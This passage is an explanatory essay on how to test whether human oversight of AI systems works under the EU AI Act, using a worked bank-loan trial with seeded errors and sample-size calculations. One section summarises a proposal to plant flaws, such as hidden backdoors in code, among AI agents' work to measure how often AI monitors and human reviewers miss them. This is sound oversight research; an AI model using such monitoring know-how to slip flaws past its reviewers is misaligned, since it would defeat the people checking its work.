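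These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late, but did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also lists Article 26 among the provisions on which the Commission issues guidelines, so the Commission could still explain that "support" includes enough time and suitable incentives.

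### What the EDPS says about working conditions

The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) goes further than the Act, though it is not a legal interpretation. It recommends stable contracts, fair wages, healthy working hours and enough time to review each decision. It also recommends that overseers be able to override a system without fearing consequences from their employer.

Working conditions can discourage overseers from checking or overriding an automated system. Poland's public employment services used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to review automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but performance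 targets rewarded the number of notices they issued, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

An employer can influence overseers without setting a target. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that included experiments with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness even when those interests were only implicit.

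This is good evidence that working conditions can undermine oversight. But the EDPS doesn't report what share of errors overseers caught in these cases, so an employer can't use them to estimate how many more errors its staff would find with better pay or fewer files. The EDPS calls for standard ways to measure how well overseers perform.

### Checklists and empirical tests

A regulator could check compliance by using a checklist or by measuring what overseers do. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, regard these as two ends of a range. The table's first column paraphrases their examples of checklist items, and the other columns apply them to the bank.

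| Checklist item | How the bank could meet it and still miss errors | What a test could measure |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer knows about her tendency to over-trust AI | She saw one slide about it during her induction | How often she accepts a wrong recommendation |
| Her training covers the system's limitations | She knows it misjudges seasonal workers but has no time to open their accounts | Her catch rate for seasonal workers |
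| She can stop the system | Stopping it makes her miss her quota | Whether she stops it when it malfunctions |

A checklist is cheap, and an auditor can use the same one at many banks. But it can lead a regulator to assume, without evidence, that oversight works. It is also hard to know when the list is complete, because there are many more items it could include, such as the overseer's skills and the length of her shifts.

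Empirical tests measure performance directly, but they cost more and need people who know how to run experiments. A result from one bank may not apply to another, or even to the same bank after it updates the system or replaces its staff. Langer and colleagues also point out that some questions may take several studies to answer.

Both methods work poorly when people disagree about the right answer, as they do about fairness. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify in hindsight whatever it had done. Small businesses would be unsure whether they were breaking the law.

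Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That rule would miss the bank in the table, whose checklist result is clear. A better trigger would be the potential harm from errors, or a warning sign in the bank's records, such as officers approving files without opening them. Article 26 already requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Those logs may show when an officer accepted a recommendation, but the bank might need separate records of which documents the officer opened.

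### Testing before and after deployment

Ben Green proposed that government agencies should need empirical evidence that human oversight works before they use an algorithm. Others wanted similar requirements in the AI Act. In a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) called for tests of whether human oversight is feasible and effective in each case, and whether feedback improves it. Walter argued that nobody should rely on oversight by people who failed to prevent harm or made it worse. An article in The Parliament Magazine called for randomised controlled trials in the conformity assessment, which a high-risk system must pass before its provider can sell it. Article 14 of the final Act does not require such trials.

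A trial at that stage would leave out much of what determines diligence, because the provider runs it before the bank has set any quotas or bonuses. Suppose officers in the provider's trial review 126 files a day and catch 80% of errors. If the bank then sets a quota of 560, the earlier calculation suggests they will catch only 11%. The provider can test whether people are able to spot the system's errors with the screens and information it supplies, but only the bank can test whether its own officers do so in their normal jobs.

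The bank could gather that evidence in a small pilot before using the system for everyone. Each EU country must have at least one regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027. Providers can try out AI systems there under supervision, including in real-world conditions. Although lawmakers designed sandboxes for testing systems, a provider and a bank could also use one to test the overseers.

*The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the AI Act, proposes "incentive-based ethical stress testing". The bank could do this by measuring its officers' performance under the incentives most likely to make them careless, such as a quota at the end of a busy month. It should not create those conditions for real applicants, because it expects them to cause more wrong decisions. It could use closed files instead, or compare months that were busy anyway with quieter ones. With live applications,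 it is safer to randomise a change that the bank hopes will help.

### A test at the bank

Suppose the bank wants to know what share of errors its officers catch, and whether a bonus would increase it. They review 126 files a day, which gives them time to check every file carefully, and the AI system is wrong in 1% of cases. The test could work like this:

1. The bank chooses 46 officers at random from those who normally review the system's recommendations. They keep their usual quota, screens and managers, since these are part of what the test measures. If the bank asked for volunteers, it might get its most confident officers.
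2. People outside the lending team write fictitious applications. Half contain a seeded error, meaning a wrong recommendation that the bank has planted to measure how well officers check. In the other half the recommendation is right, but the application looks just as unusual.
3. For four weeks, the bank records everyone's overrides under normal pay.
4. A computer then assigns half of the officers at random to a bonus. They earn £10 for each error they correct and lose £10 of the bonus for each wrong override. The others keep their normal pay, and the bank promises them the same opportunity later so that they have less reason to resent the test.
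5. Over the next eight weeks, each officer receives 20 seeded errors and 20 correct fictitious files at unpredictable times, among about 5,000 ordinary files.
6. Experienced reviewers decide whether each override of an ordinary file was right, without knowing which group the officer was in.
7. The bank compares the groups' catch rates on seeded errors and their false override rates on ordinary files. Before the test begins, it writes down which results would lead it to adopt the bonus, redesign the job or stop relying on the officers.

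The catch rate among officers on normal pay shows how well oversight works now, and comparing it with the rate among officers offered the bonus shows what the bonus changes. If the bonus did not raise the catch rate, that would not prove that officers are unable to catch more errors, since £10 might be too little to motivate them. The seeded errors raise the overall error rate only from 1% to about 1.4%. Planting many more would make the test less realistic, because people are better at noticing errors when errors are common.

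### How many errors the test needs

Suppose officers on normal pay catch 60% of errors and the bank wants to be able to detect a rise to 75%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If every case is independent, the number of errors needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))]² / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²,

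where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two catch rates and *p̄* is their average. With 60% and 75%, this comes to about 152 errors per group. Smaller improvements take far more. A rise from 60% to 65% would need about 1,470.

If the system is wrong 1% of the time, each group would need about 15,200 ordinary files to encounter 152 errors. At a 0.1% error rate, it would need 152,000. A large bank may process that many files quickly, but finding the errors is laborious because somebody has to establish the right answer for every file, including those the officers approved. At three minutes per file, checking 15,200 files would take 760 hours per group. If the bank seeds the errors itself, it avoids this work because it already knows where they are.

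### Why 20 errors per officer count for less than 20

The figure of 152 is right only if each error gives the bank completely new information, as it would if 152 different officers each received one. But an officer who opens every applicant's accounts will probably catch most of her 20 errors, and one who approves everything unread will miss all of hers. In either case, the bank could guess the twentieth result fairly well from the first few.

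Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, *ρ*, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between officers. If each officer receives *m* seeded errors, the bank has to multiply 152 by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. The table uses a *ρ* of 0.1, which means officers' true catch rates have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

| Seeded errors per officer | Errors needed per group | Officers needed per group |
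|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 152 |
| 10 | 289 | 29 |
| 20 | 441 | 23 |
| 50 | 897 | 18 |
| 100 | 1,657 | 17 |

With 20 errors each, the bank needs 23 officers per group, or 46 in total. Giving each officer more errors soon stops helping, and with fewer than 16 officers per group, no number of errors would be enough. The bank should recruit a few extra officers because some will leave or fall ill, and the formula slightly underestimates the number needed for groups this small. Relying on ordinary errors instead would have meant rereading about 44,100 files per group to find 441 errors.

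Clustering also makes the estimate of current performance less precise. If the 23 officers on normal pay catch 60% of their 460 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 68%. Treating the errors as independent would make the interval too narrow, at about 56% to 64%.

The seeded errors should vary as well. If all the officers received the same 20, the bank would learn only how well they catch those 20, and officers could warn one another about them. Drawing each officer's errors from a larger pool reduces both problems.

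### When a higher catch rate is not an improvement

Officers can raise their catch rate just by overriding more readily, so the bank also has to compare false override rates. The table shows three possible results for every 10,000 ordinary files, 100 of which contain an error.

| | Normal pay | Bonus, same false override rate | Bonus, higher false override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 75% | 75% |
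| False override rate | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.75% |
| Errors corrected | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 50 | 50 | 74 |
| Net improvement | 10 | 25 | 1 |

In the last column, the bonus improves performance on the seeded errors, as the bank hoped, but makes the bank's decisions worse overall. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, an increase of about 0.15 percentage points in the false override rate is enough to cancel the benefit.

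Such a small increase is hard to detect. If officers' false override rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a simple comparison of two groups of 23 would reliably detect only rises of about 0.25 points or more. The bank therefore records overrides for four weeks before the bonus starts, so that it can compare each officer with her own earlier rate. If officers' habits are stable, this lowers the detectable rise to about 0.15 points. Reviewing the roughly 4,000 overrides in the whole test would cost about £40,000 at the £10 per override assumed earlier. If the result is still unclear, the bank should report the range of increases consistent with the data, because a statistically insignificant rise may still be large enough to matter.

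### Errors that never reach an overseer

The test above assumes that officers see every file. Many organisations use software to decide what people will review, so a seeded error may never reach a person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a measure for companies where AI agents do much of the research and programming, AI monitors check most of that work, and less than 0.01% of the agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety reviewers. It suggests planting flaws throughout the agents' activity, such as a code change containing a hidden way into the system, and calculating the share that both the monitors and the people miss.

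Suppose the monitors flag 70% of the planted flaws and human reviewers recognise 90% of those. A test of the reviewers alone would show a 90% detection rate, but the whole process would miss 37% of the planted flaws. A bank that acts on confident recommendations without an officer's review should likewise plant some errors among them. Officers could not catch these errors however motivated they were, so the bank should report one detection rate for the files its officers saw and another for the whole process.

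*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also proposes measuring how long the monitor takes to flag an agent's action, how long a human then takes to review the flag, and how long a fix takes after the review. A reviewer who recognises a dangerous change a week after it took effect may have caught it too late.

### Threat images at airports

Airport security already plants test cases in ordinary work. Screeners watch X-ray images of baggage in which real weapons are extremely rare. The EDPS describes how Threat Image Projection shows them realistic but fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells them whether they caught or missed each one. The EDPS presents this as a way to keep overseers of automated systems alert.

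The example shows that seeding can be part of a routine job. It is weaker evidence that seeding improves detection, since the EDPS does not report how many more threats screeners found because of it. Seeding is also harder for a bank than for an airport. An airport can use a picture of a gun, which has a clear right answer and needs no supporting records, but a bank would have to give a fictitious loan applicant bank statements, an employment history and perhaps someone to answer the phone.

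Immediate feedback helps with training but interferes with measurement. If the bank tells an officer that she has just missed a seeded error, she will probably read the next few files more carefully, and the test will record how well she works after a reminder. The bank should wait until the eight weeks are over to give feedback. After that, it could keep seeding errors permanently and give feedback each time. This would measure how officers perform with reminders, which would be fair because reminders would now be part of the job.

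### Gaming and observation

Officers may learn to recognise the seeded files. Fictitious applicants might all have suspiciously round salaries, for example, or never phone to ask about their loans. Suppose officers catch 60% of errors when they don't know a file is fake, but recognise three eighths of the seeded files and always override the AI on those. Their measured catch rate will be 75%, but real applicants will be no better off.

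Officers with a bonus have more reason to learn the signs that a file is fictitious, which could distort the comparison. The correct fictitious files help, since an officer who overrides everything that looks fake will get half of them wrong. The bank can also base its seeded errors on mistakes the system has made before, and reread a random sample of ordinary files to see whether officers catch real errors at a similar rate. A sample of 3,000 would contain only about 30 real errors, so it would reveal only a large difference.

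Managers can also game the test by reducing the quota while it is running or choosing seeded errors that anyone could spot. An outside body should write the errors, keep the list and compare the officers' workload during the test with that of previous months.

Even honest officers may work differently because they know about the test. Since both groups know, this affects the comparison between them less than it affects the estimate of how many errors officers normally catch. The bank can check its logs for this effect. If officers opened the accounts in 75% of files before the bank announced the test and in 95% afterwards, the test probably overstates their usual catch rate.

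Testing officers secretly would avoid this, but those who found out might stop trusting the bank. A reasonable compromise is to tell officers and their representatives that there will be seeded errors, but not when, and to run the test long enough for the novelty to wear off. The bank should also promise not to discipline anyone over the results. Otherwise the test would introduce a fear of blame that is not normally part of the job, and the results would partly reflect that fear.

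### When a seeded error escapes

When an airport screener misses a projected gun, nothing dangerous gets through, because the gun exists only on her screen. In other work, missing a seeded error can cause real harm. If a hospital tested a doctor by changing the recommendation for a real patient, and the doctor missed the change, the patient could receive the wrong treatment. The hospital should instead invent a patient, or use an old case in a way that cannot affect anyone's care.

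A wrong refusal cannot harm the bank's fictitious applicants, but the bank's computers may process their files as real. The computers could pay out a loan, send a record to a credit agency or add the decision to the data used to retrain the AI system. Each seeded file therefore needs a hidden marker that stops the decision from taking effect. If officers on normal pay miss 40% of the seeded errors and those with the bonus miss 25%, the marker will have to stop about 300 wrong decisions during the test. A marker that worked 99% of the time would still let about three through, so someone should account for every seeded file by the end of each day.

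Planted flaws in software need even stricter controls, because one left in the released version could let an attacker in. The company could plant them in a separate copy of the code, but reviewers might notice that it was only a copy. If the company plants them in the code that people are working on, it should automatically block the release until someone confirms that every planted flaw is gone.

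Seeded errors can also affect how overseers treat real ones. An officer who finds a bizarre recommendation may assume it is a test and override it without warning the team that runs the system, who would need to know if the fault were real. The bank should tell her to report every serious error as if it were real, and let the people who hold the list of seeded errors check which ones they planted.
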